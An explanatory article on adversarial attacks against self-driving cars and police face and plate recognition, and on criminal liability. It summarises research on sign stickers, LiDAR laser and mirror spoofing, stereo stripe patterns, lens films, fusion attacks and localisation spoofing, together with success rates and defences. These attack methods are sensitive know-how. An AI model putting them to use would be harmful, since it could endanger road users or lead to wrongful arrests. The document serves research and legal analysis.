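# Adversarial attacks on self-driving vehicles and police recognition systems, and the criminal liability they raise

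## The systems, the attacks and the elements of a crime

An adversarial attack makes a machine-learning system err by giving it an input chosen for that purpose, without breaking into its software. The input can be a few stickers on a road sign, a pair of printed spectacle frames or a laser pulse fired at a car's sensor, if someone chose it for its effect on a machine. The targets considered here are vehicles that drive themselves wholly or partly, and the systems police use to recognise faces and number plates. A vehicle that misreads the road can injure people, and a face search that returns the wrong person can lead officers to arrest an innocent person.

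Researchers knew of the weakness before deep learning took off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early cases to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two teams independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks, the models that now process most images in cars and in face recognition. Lawyers took up the subject later. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out that legislators wrote anti-hacking laws with break-ins in mind, but a person who gets a driverless car to misread a stop sign may not have broken into any system.

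### From sensor to steering wheel

Engineers usually divide an automated vehicle's work into perception (identifying what surrounds the vehicle), planning (choosing a path) and control (steering, accelerating and braking to follow that path).

A self-driving vehicle relies on several types of sensor, each with its own weaknesses. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, compares them. Cameras are cheap and record colour, so only they can read a sign or a traffic light, but they measure distance poorly and work badly in poor light. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to produce a precise three-dimensional cloud of points, but it doesn't record colour. Radar copes with bad weather and measures the speed of objects, but its picture is coarse. Ultrasonic sensors reach about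 two metres and mostly help with parking.

Manufacturers combine these sensors very differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's recent hardware. For the sixth-generation system of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, it lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars. If an attack deceives only the cameras, a Waymo may well have LiDAR measurements that contradict them, while a Tesla with this hardware has none.

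The next step is detection, in which a neural network takes in the camera image and returns a list of objects, each with a box around it, a label ("pedestrian", "stop sign") and a confidence score. The software typically discards any object whose score is below a set cut-off. An attacker can push a real object's score below the cut-off so that it drops off the list (a hiding attack), produce a confident detection where there is nothing (an appearing attack), or change the label without changing the box.

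A single frame gives a vehicle too little information to drive on, so tracking software assigns each object an identifier and tries to keep it consistent from one frame to the next. The software also estimates the object's heading and speed and predicts where it will go. Brief errors are therefore less useful to an attacker, because an object missed in one frame may remain in the track. But an error that lasts long enough to enter the track can also distort the prediction.

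Vehicles with several kinds of sensor must also combine their data, a process called sensor fusion. In early fusion, the software merges raw or nearly raw data (for instance, by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image) and then looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the results. It might treat a LiDAR box and a camera box as the same car if their overlap, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. Gupta and Passerone note that early fusion lets a disturbance in one sensor's data spread into the merged data, while late fusion keeps separate results that engineers can check against each other.

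Adding sensors does not necessarily make a vehicle safer. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, reports that late fusion remains vulnerable to an attacker who deceives several sensors at once, and that the rule for reconciling conflicting sensors can itself be attacked. It also found that few researchers had tested fusion at all, compared with the number who had attacked a camera or a LiDAR alone, so least is known about the component that should provide the safety margin.

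The planning stage then combines the detected objects with the vehicle's own position, which comes from satellite signals, motion sensors and maps. It predicts what other road users will do and plots a series of waypoints. A counterfeit satellite signal disrupts this stage by corrupting the vehicle's estimate of its position, without affecting its perception of the road. Finally, the control stage converts the waypoints into throttle, steering and brake commands.

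Khan and colleagues stress that each stage depends on the one before being correct, so an error in perception can lead to a sudden stop or a collision. Whether it does in a given case has to be tested, but according to *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of "end-to-end" systems (which learn the whole process from camera to driving command), most earlier work tested one module by itself and did not measure the effect on the drive. There are therefore two measures of success. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect, which is often just a wrong label. System-level success means that the attack changed what the vehicle did on the road.

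### Who is driving

Most cars with automated features still need a driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE, sets out the usual scale, which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation under all conditions. Levels 1 and 2 are driver support. A Level 2 car may steer and keep its distance at the same time, but the human remains the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to SAE's summary chart (2021). From Level 3 upwards, the system drives while the feature is on. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody has to take over within the area or conditions for which the company designed the service.

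Some details of the standard matter for later questions of guilt. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. Roles depend on what a person is expected to do, so a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on "still has the role of driver". Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment, so even a car with no self-driving feature can brake for something that isn't there.

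An attack on a Level 2 vehicle has to work on the driving system and also get past a driver who may notice the error and correct it, but who may not be paying attention. A Level 4 vehicle may have no one inside who can correct the error.

### How police search for a face or a plate

A phone with face unlock compares the face in front of it with a single stored face. Police more often need to identify an unknown person, which means searching many stored faces for a match. The UK Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists three forms of the technology. In retrospective recognition, police search using images after an event. Live recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, and in operator-initiated recognition an officer photographs someone on the spot.

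The search starts from a probe, an image of the unknown person, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera. Software locates the face, and a neural network converts it into a template, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The system then compares the probe's template with those in a gallery, a database of known faces. In New York, the gallery consists of arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026).

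Each comparison yields a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, pictured as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The software ranks the gallery by score and returns the candidates above a threshold. In live recognition, a score above the threshold triggers an alert, as defined in the College of Policing's *Terminology* for British forces. The score measures how alike the two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. A ranked list can look authoritative even when the person in the probe isn't in the gallery.

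The US Department of Justice and Department of Homeland Security advise agencies to review the top candidates by hand and to treat a result as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause (the level of suspicion that an arrest requires in the United States). The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* likewise allows results to be released only as leads. If agencies follow this guidance, an attack on the software alone should not be enough to lead to an arrest.

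Someone who attacks such a system is attempting either evasion, which means avoiding a match with their own record, or impersonation, which means producing a match with someone else's. NIST uses "evasion attack" more broadly, for any attempt to mislead a trained model with a doctored input. A false match occurs when the system links an image to the wrong person, whether or not there was an attack.

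Number-plate readers are simpler than face searches, which measure degrees of likeness. A camera photographs a passing vehicle, and software finds the plate, reads the characters and looks them up in a list of wanted vehicles. The system usually stores the time and place as well. A plate is a short code, so one wrong character can point to another person's car.

### Choosing the change

Write x for the input, say the pixel values of an image, and f for the model. The attacker looks for a change d such that

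f(x + d) = the output the attacker wants,

where d must stay within some limit. In the classic laboratory setting the limit is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. If the attacker has a particular wrong answer in mind, researchers call the attack targeted. If any wrong answer will do, it is untargeted.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use simple arithmetic to explain why a tiny d can be enough. A very simple model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. It answers "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" if it is below. Suppose the input is a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, represented by 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative.

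An attacker can shift each pixel by 0.02, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. On a screen with 256 shades of grey, that is about five shades, which few people would notice. Each pixel changes the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 change it in the same direction, so the total change is 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. An image that scored −1, a "no", now scores +1, a "yes". If the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, its probability for "yes" rises from 27% to 73%.

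In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each pixel stays the same as n grows, so if the weights also stayed the same size, an image with four times as many pixels would let the attacker move the score by 8.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because the changes to individual pixels largely cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, the expected change in the score is zero and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the deliberate change achieves. This is why a model can work well with a dirty lens and still fail on a pattern that looks no worse than dirt. Tests with random disturbances are therefore a poor measure of resistance to an attacker.

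Goodfellow and colleagues tested the arithmetic on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, a visible change that leaves the digits easy for people to read. Neural networks have no single list of weights, so they used the model's own error function to estimate which way to shift each pixel to cause errors. One such network then got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. Training on adversarial images cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise left it between 86% and 90%.

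The arithmetic is exact for the simple model, but it is much less clear whether it explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves like a weighted sum near an image, and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions with different weights, more than a path in a random direction did. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reported no consensus on the cause. The example is best taken as proof that many small changes can add up to a large one, not as a full theory. Attackers don't need the theory, because they can use calculation or trial and error to find a direction that increases the network's error.

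An attacker on the street can't adjust every pixel that reaches a car's camera. A physical attack works through objects, light or signals in front of the sensor, so the limit on d changes to allow heavy alteration of a small area and none elsewhere. A patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed for this purpose. It has to work despite differences in viewing distance, angle and lighting, and despite the limitations of the camera, all of which NIST lists. Object detectors add another difficulty, because the attacker must defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes.

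The standard remedy is to choose a d that works on average over many simulated views of the object. A pattern that still works as a car drives past is usually far more conspicuous than a shift of five shades of grey. A laboratory result on stored images is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a road.

### What the attacker has to know

The example was a white-box attack, because the attacker had to know the weights to pick the harmful direction for each pixel. NIST defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data, and says that researchers study such attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. If the system reveals its confidence scores, the attacker can estimate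 the harmful direction from how the scores change as the input changes. If it reveals only the final answer, the search is harder, though NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attack made with partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights, is called grey-box.

An attacker can easily send a thousand queries to a website, but doing the same to a moving car or a police database is harder. The attacker can instead build the attack on a model that is open to inspection, then use it on the hidden one. This is called transfer, and it often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Calo and colleagues describe how researchers altered a picture of a dog using a publicly available model, and a commercial image service with unknown internals labelled it "veil". Transfer is far from certain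 to work, though. When Goodfellow and colleagues swapped attacks between an ordinary network and one they had trained to resist them, the error rates were 40.9% in one direction and 19.6% in the other. Calo and colleagues add that attacks which transfer generally need larger distortions, which people might notice.

Real attackers may do none of this. NIST recounts a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing anything.

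### Deceiving, breaking in and poisoning

In an adversarial attack, the software runs exactly as its makers wrote it, but on an input that the attacker arranged. The attacker may never touch the vehicle or connect to it. Someone who steals a password and rewrites a car's software also makes the car misbehave, but that is an ordinary computer intrusion, which NIST leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

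Data poisoning happens earlier than the other attacks, before the model is finished. The attacker plants or alters examples in the data from which the model learns. Calo and colleagues give the example of an adversary who labels all the rabbits in a training set as dogs. A subtler version is the backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Researchers have built backdoors into face recognition, with sunglasses or earrings as the trigger. The attacker needs access to the training data or the model, and someone must later present the trigger at the scene.

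One person can combine all three, for instance by stealing a model to study it and then carrying out a white-box attack on it from the roadside. These are still separate acts in law, and a statute that clearly covers the theft may not cover placing the sticker.

### What a crime requires

A crime usually requires prohibited conduct (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). For some offences, called result crimes, the prosecution must also prove that the conduct caused a particular harm.

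One offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, illustrates how the elements of a crime combine. As Calo and colleagues quote it, it applies to a person who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and who "as a result of such conduct, intentionally causes damage" without authorization to a protected computer. The conduct is the transmission, the result is the damage, and "as a result of" is the causal link. The prosecutor must prove both mental elements, knowledge for the transmission and intention for the damage.

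Legal systems grade the mental element of a crime, though the definitions vary. Suppose someone puts a patch on a stop sign and a car runs into a cyclist. The person acted with intention if they wanted the collision, and with knowledge if they were practically certain it would happen. They were reckless if they saw a serious risk and went ahead without justification, and negligent if they failed to see a risk that any reasonable person would have seen. The same person can have different states of mind about different parts of the event. They may have meant to put up the patch and meant the car to misread the sign, but never thought about cyclists. Which offence fits depends largely on their state of mind about the collision.

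The first test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. This can be hard to answer for machine-learning systems, because they also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. If a car sometimes misses an ordinary stop sign, the prosecution has to show that the patch caused this particular miss. An attack's success rate in a laboratory is relevant but not conclusive. The link between the act and the harm must also be close enough to blame the person for the result, and a later event, such as a decision by a driver or a police officer, can sometimes break that link.

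Placing an adversarial patch can be a crime even if no car ever misreads it. Some offences prohibit the conduct itself, whether or not harm follows. A person whose plan failed may also be guilty of attempt, though attempt commonly requires intention even where recklessness would be enough for the completed crime.

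## Laboratory tests of attacks on cameras and LiDAR

### Road signs

The best-known experiment in the field used a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed where to place the stickers so that a neural network would label the sign as a speed limit. They knew the network's weights, so this was a white-box attack. The network mislabeled the sign in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

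The researchers had already cropped the sign out of the picture, so the network only had to name it, not find it in a street scene. The network did not control the car, which a person was driving. The experiment showed that a pattern on a real object can still cause misclassification as distance and angle change. The researchers did not test whether a self-driving car would have run the stop sign.

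A sticker attack needs a real sign to alter, and a road inspector may notice the stickers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack, which needs no sign. They used a model that generates pictures from written descriptions to make images that look like company logos or graffiti but that a recognition system detects as a particular road sign. An attacker could put such an image on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. In the engineers' opinion, which is not a legal ruling, this would break no traffic regulations because nobody has defaced a sign or made a fake one.

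The researchers developed the images on models they could inspect and relied on these images to work against other models too. In physical tests with several types of sign and at varying distances, angles and light levels, the average success rate was 83.3%. That was about 3.6 times the rate of an earlier method that also used an image generator, and 4.9 times that of a method that adjusted individual pixels.

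The images also must not look like signs to people, or the attacker has merely made a counterfeit sign. The earlier image generator often failed to meet this requirement. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants took its images for ordinary road signs. The generator's training also limits the attack. Before the researchers added ways to steer the style of the images, their method succeeded in 82.2% of trials with stop signs but only 14.6% with Chinese speed-limit signs, which the generator's training had barely covered.

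In simulation, their images caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while images from the earlier methods never did. They also ran trials on two production cars. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes a variation that uses anamorphic images, which look right only from one viewpoint, such as that of an approaching car. The researchers tested it in simulation against four object detectors.

### False points from a laser

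A LiDAR computes distance from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

distance = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means a surface 15 metres away. If light from an attacker's laser reaches the receiver at the right moment, the sensor records a point where there is nothing. To hide an object, the attacker overwrites or masks its genuine echoes.

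Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) carried out the first security study of LiDAR perception in automated vehicles, aiming to make an obstacle appear close in front of the car. A detector responds to clusters of points with a plausible shape, so a few stray points aren't enough. Researchers have therefore computed small sets of points that a given detector will mistake for an object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. They caution that some of this work optimised the points in simulation, and that it is unclear how reliably real equipment could produce them.

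On the street, an attacker's laser can also inject only sparse points within a narrow angle, and fog or heavy rain weakens the attack as well as the sensor. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature to reject light from other sources. Researchers have attacked some of these sensors too, but Zhang and colleagues judge that it remains difficult to make an object appear within five metres of a car that has a modern sensor and a robust detector. At that range, a phantom would make the car brake at once.

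### Mirrors

A mirror can produce similar errors without a laser, because it redirects the car's own pulses. If it deflects them away from an object so that no echo returns, the object vanishes from the point cloud. A phantom appears when a pulse bounces off the mirror, hits something else and returns by the same path. The LiDAR calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, which places it behind the mirror. If the mirror is 6 metres away and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the point appears 10 metres away.

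In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in a closed car park. Their research car, a Kia Soul with a LiDAR on the roof, ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. For the hiding attack, the car stood still with a traffic cone four metres ahead and a mirror between them. In every run, the cone's points disappeared from the LiDAR data, and Autoware's map of the surroundings showed free road at that spot. But the mirror was itself an obstacle, and the researchers reported no trial in which the car drove itself towards the hidden cone.

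They tested the appearing attack on a moving car, at 8 km/h. With the smallest area of mirror, the detector reported an unknown object with low confidence. With a larger area it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with the largest, 74%. (In USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security symposium, the abstract of the later conference version ties the 74% to the smallest area, which contradicts the detailed results.)

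The researchers then let Autoware drive. It stopped the car for the phantom "in every successful attack", sometimes well before the turn and sometimes abruptly, when the car was almost through it. That phrase leaves out any attempts that failed, so it doesn't give a success rate. The test is still rare evidence that an attack can work against a whole driving system on a physical vehicle, though the car was moving at little more than walking pace and its detector used only LiDAR.

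The collisions took place only in simulation. Yahia and colleagues used equations fitted to their measurements to add phantom points to a simulated car's data. The car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it with all three mirror arrangements they tried. The outcome also depended on the second car, which followed a basic rule for keeping its distance. A driver who left a longer gap might have stopped in time.

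### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other, which is further for near objects than for distant ones:

distance = f × b / s,

where f is the cameras' focal length in pixels, b is the gap between them and s is the shift in pixels. Take f = 1,000 and b = 0.3 metres. A shift of 30 pixels then means a distance of 10 metres. Now suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image. Each stripe in the left image matches several in the right one, so shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit as well as 30 does, and the software may report 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

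The University of Florida's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi's group at the university, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. Rampazzi stresses that the error can also occur without an attacker, for instance in front of a striped fence. Investigators might therefore struggle to tell whether a crash was caused by an attack. The announcement includes no success rates or speeds, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how dangerous it is.

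Repetition alone may do very little. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that when a pattern was simply repeated on a small patch, the software estimated the patch's distance at 7.1 metres, close to the true distance of 7. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more elaborate structure. The Florida group found that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The two findings are compatible if structure and placement matter as much as repetition.

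Researchers have also used stereo errors to hide objects. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a surface texture that makes an object's measured depth blend into the background. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real stereo images. Under the attack, a full set of driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) includes a moving test that used a ground robot rather than a car. The robot, with its cameras at about the height of an SUV, drove towards two patches and stopped two metres away, recording about 144 pairs of images per test. It carried no LiDAR, so the researchers judged the errors against depth values they had estimated from images, which are less reliable than direct measurements.

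### A film over the sensor

At the same symposium in August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues of the Technical University of Munich won the best paper award for *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. They used a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. With the film in place, a camera or LiDAR covers a different area from the one the vehicle's software assumes. If the view turns by 20°, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears about 7 metres to one side, roughly two lanes.

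The researchers tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. According to the USENIX abstract, a 20° shift seriously disrupted the camera's lane detection and the LiDAR's odometry (the estimate of the vehicle's movement from successive scans). The abstract describes a swerve into the opposite lane as a potential consequence. Object detectors put objects in the wrong places with nearly the same confidence as before, so a safety monitor that reacts to low confidence would probably miss the attack.

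Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker must touch the car to apply a patch, though the car's sensors can be reached from outside. Attacks using signs, lasers and mirrors need no contact, which may affect which offence is charged. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied a related attack that also works at the lens, where scratches can change the depth that software estimates.

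### Does sensor fusion protect the car?

A common and partly valid reply to these experiments is that a real car can check one sensor against another. If a laser removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect them. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which combining sensor data improved resistance to attacks on a single sensor.

How much fusion helps depends on what the software does when the sensors' readings conflict. If it accepts an obstacle only when both the camera and the LiDAR detect it, a mirror phantom has no effect, because the camera shows an empty road. But an attacker can then make the car miss a real object by hiding it from just one sensor. If detection by either sensor is enough, the attacker has to hide the object from both, but a phantom in either one can stop the car. Designers can weight the sensors differently in different conditions,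 but some form of this trade-off will remain.

Yahia and colleagues considered a monitor that would flag any LiDAR object without a counterpart in the camera image. In poor light, however, a camera misses real obstacles that the LiDAR detects, and a simple monitor would discard those as phantoms. They suggested that the car might slow down until the conflict resolves. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to obstruct traffic. They did not build the monitor.

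Attackers can also make false data from one sensor consistent with data from the other. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. When it detects a car, the car could be anywhere inside a widening pyramid of space, called a frustum, that extends from the lens through the box around the car in the image. False LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum are consistent with the image. Researchers at Duke University found that points placed this way could disrupt camera–LiDAR fusion, which earlier laser attacks could not. Their paper *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the frustum attack worked against three LiDAR-only designs and three fusion designs, and that three specialised LiDAR defences failed to detect it. The attack needs a real object in the camera's view, but there usually is one on a busy road.

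Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, went further and tried to make both sensors detect the same phantom object. In their scenario, an attacker projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. They simulated the attack without building either device. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, pasted a car or a pedestrian into each camera image and added a cluster of LiDAR points at the same place, 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attempt succeeded if the system detected an object of the intended type in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. Attempts succeeded in 342 scenes (85.5%), with a rate of 88% for false cars and 83% for false pedestrians.

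That figure is not enough to judge fusion. Khan and Hasan took their phantoms from a library of real cars and pedestrians in the same collection, so the system received data much like those from a real object, which a good detector should report. They also used PointPillars, a detection network designed for LiDAR data only, and gave no success rate for the LiDAR points alone, so the pasted picture may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The successful false pedestrians were marginal, with half scoring 0.56 or less.

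The experiment supports the conclusion that early fusion, which merges camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects, offers little protection when both sets of data have been falsified to match. Producing matching false data on a road would be far harder than inserting it into a recording. The attacker would have to estimate how the car's camera and LiDAR are aligned, target both within tens of milliseconds of each other and keep correcting the aim as the car moved.

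Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (the vehicle's estimate of its own position). Researchers had tested only four of them against a system with sensor fusion, so for most published attacks, nobody has reported whether a second sensor would have stopped them.

### Other countermeasures

A LiDAR that recognises its own pulses can reject an attacker's laser, but it can't stop mirror attacks this way because mirrors return the car's own light. Yahia and colleagues proposed analysing the returning pulse, because a mirror reflects light differently from a rough surface such as cloth or asphalt. They have not built this defence, which would need large LiDAR datasets labelled with the material of each surface.

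The researchers tried a thermal camera. The mirror showed up as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt, and where the LiDAR reported a phantom car, the image showed only the temperature of the ground. Thermal cameras have low resolution, though, and in hot weather there may be little contrast. A real object at the same temperature as the road could also look like a phantom, so ignoring everything that gives off no distinct heat would be risky. Thermal cameras are also vulnerable to attack. Rampazzi's group simulated several ways of deceiving them and warned some manufacturers, as heise online reports in *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*.

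Defences designed against a single type of attack have performed better in their designers' own tests. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues studied an attack that imitates the "shadow" behind a solid object, the area from which a LiDAR receives no echoes. They tested it at distances of 1 to 14 metres and reported that their defence, BB-Validator, succeeded every time while detection of real objects remained accurate. The Florida group changed conventional stereo software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and also modified the neural networks. Both defences are recent, and a perfect score against a known attack is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who has studied it.

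The same problem affects adversarial training, in which engineers include attacks in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that many methods for making models more robust offer no guarantee, and that attacks which adapt to the defence remain a serious problem. They see more promise in checks for consistency over time and space, because an attacker on a real road rarely has precise control from one frame to the next. Such checks can flag an object that jumps three metres between frames or suddenly appears in the middle of a lane, even if each frame looks plausible on its own.

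### From a wrong detection to a collision

Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram for each attack to trace how errors travel through a vehicle's software. Each diagram gives the conditions under which an error passes from one stage to the next. Two experts drew each diagram independently, then resolved their differences. The method relies on judgement and yields no probabilities, but it shows where an attack is likely to fail.

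Many attacks fail at tracking, which smooths over brief faults. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian in 85% of frames, and the camera delivers ten frames a second. If the frames were independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden through a two-second approach only about 4% of the time (0.85 to the 20th power). In the other 96%, the tracking software would receive at least one detection, though it might need several before the car reacted. In practice, misses come in runs, because a patch that works at one distance will usually still work a tenth of a second later. The outcome therefore depends on whether a long run occurs close to the car, which an average such as 84.8% or 83.3% doesn't show.

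Tracking can help the attacker in an appearing attack, because once the software starts tracking a phantom, it can keep doing so through frames in which the phantom is missing.

The next stage, prediction, can make the car brake because of a distant detection error. A stationary phantom forces hard braking only if it appears very close to the car, where it is hardest to produce with lasers. If the phantom is further away but seems to move, the software may predict that it will cross the car's path and brake. Zhang and colleagues consider this the more feasible route, provided that the attacker can sustain a moving phantom over many frames. They also describe a physical experiment in which researchers placed objects around a parked car. The objects distorted the LiDAR's detection of the parked car, and the driving software braked hard to give way to it.

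The outcome then depends on the scene. A misread stop sign may have no effect on a vehicle whose map already records the sign. A phantom object causes a crash only if the car hits something or is hit when it suddenly stops or swerves. At a junction, that may depend on how closely the next driver is following. A hidden object is more dangerous in this respect because the car keeps driving towards it, but the object has to stay hidden until it is too late to brake.

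Few of the experiments followed an error this far. Khan and Hasan measured detection in single recorded scenes. The mirror tests included real braking at 8 km/h, but the collisions were simulated. Ma and colleagues also counted simulated emergency stops on their test platform. The diagrams of Zhang and colleagues assume separate modules for perception, tracking, prediction and planning. They leave out end-to-end systems, which may have no separate tracker to filter out a brief error.

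## Experiments in diverting a vehicle from its route

Diverting a car to a place its user did not choose is harder than making it brake once for a phantom obstacle, because the vehicle keeps measuring its position and planning a way back to its route. The attacker has to keep forcing it in a particular direction until the diversion is complete, without causing it to stop. Researchers have tried to do this by falsifying the vehicle's position, steering it from a car in front and showing it written commands.

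### A false position

Many self-driving vehicles find their position by scan matching. The software shifts and turns the latest LiDAR scan until it fits a stored map or the previous scans. It looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

Σ w × |R p + t − q|²,

where p is a point in the new scan, q is the point it seems to correspond to, and w is the weight of that pair.

Suppose 1,000 points with equal weights determine how far to the left or right the car is. An attacker falsifies 700 of them to fit a position 4 metres too far left, while the other 300 still fit the true position. The sum is smallest at 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 metres, so the software places the car 2.8 metres left of its true position. The control stage then steers right to correct a deviation that doesn't exist, and takes the car out of its lane.

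In practice the software discards pairs of points that are too far apart, and in a street with buildings on all sides it still has plenty of genuine points, so random laser interference had achieved little. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) identifies places where interference would be more effective. One roadside laser can falsify a sector of only about 80°, so the paper scores locations by how heavily the match depends on points in a single direction. The score is high on open ground with one prominent building and low between rows of houses. In simulation, overwriting genuine points with noise caused an average error of 14.1 metres when the score was used to position the laser, compared with 1.1 metres for random positions.

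The researchers then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors and ran three common localisation programs. Removing points caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on the program, and injecting false points caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. Injection probably caused smaller errors because the equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. For comparison, a car touches the lane marking after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway.

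These are errors in the estimated position, and Nagata and colleagues reported no drive in which the vehicle steered by the false estimate. They also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which left the software fewer landmarks. They assumed a vehicle on a fixed route, such as an autonomous bus, that used only LiDAR to find its position. In the diagrams by Zhang and colleagues, too, the false scan shifts the vehicle's position only if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion.

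The laser also worked only up to 50 metres away, so a car travelling at 30 km/h would be in range for about 12 seconds at most. An error of a few metres could put the car in the wrong lane or off the road, but diverting it to another address would require a long series of such devices.

The 2025 study suggested adding inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't respond to a laser. Much of the same team has since shown, in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), that this may not be enough. They attacked three programs, two of which combine LiDAR with inertial data, using a false wall that moves between scans in steps small enough for the software to keep matching it. In simulated attacks in places with plenty of landmarks, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of attacks, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. An indoor test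 with real equipment succeeded in almost every run, but the 100 runs for each recording repeated the calculations on the same data with different random starting values, so they don't represent 100 separate attacks.

The same paper proposes a defence that uses the inertial data to keep a separate estimate of the vehicle's movement and compares it with the LiDAR's. If the two disagree by too much, the system ignores the LiDAR until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the system's alarms were correct and it caught 97% of the attack's effects. LiDARs with varied pulse timing may also defeat the attack, because it depends on knowing the sensor's scan pattern.

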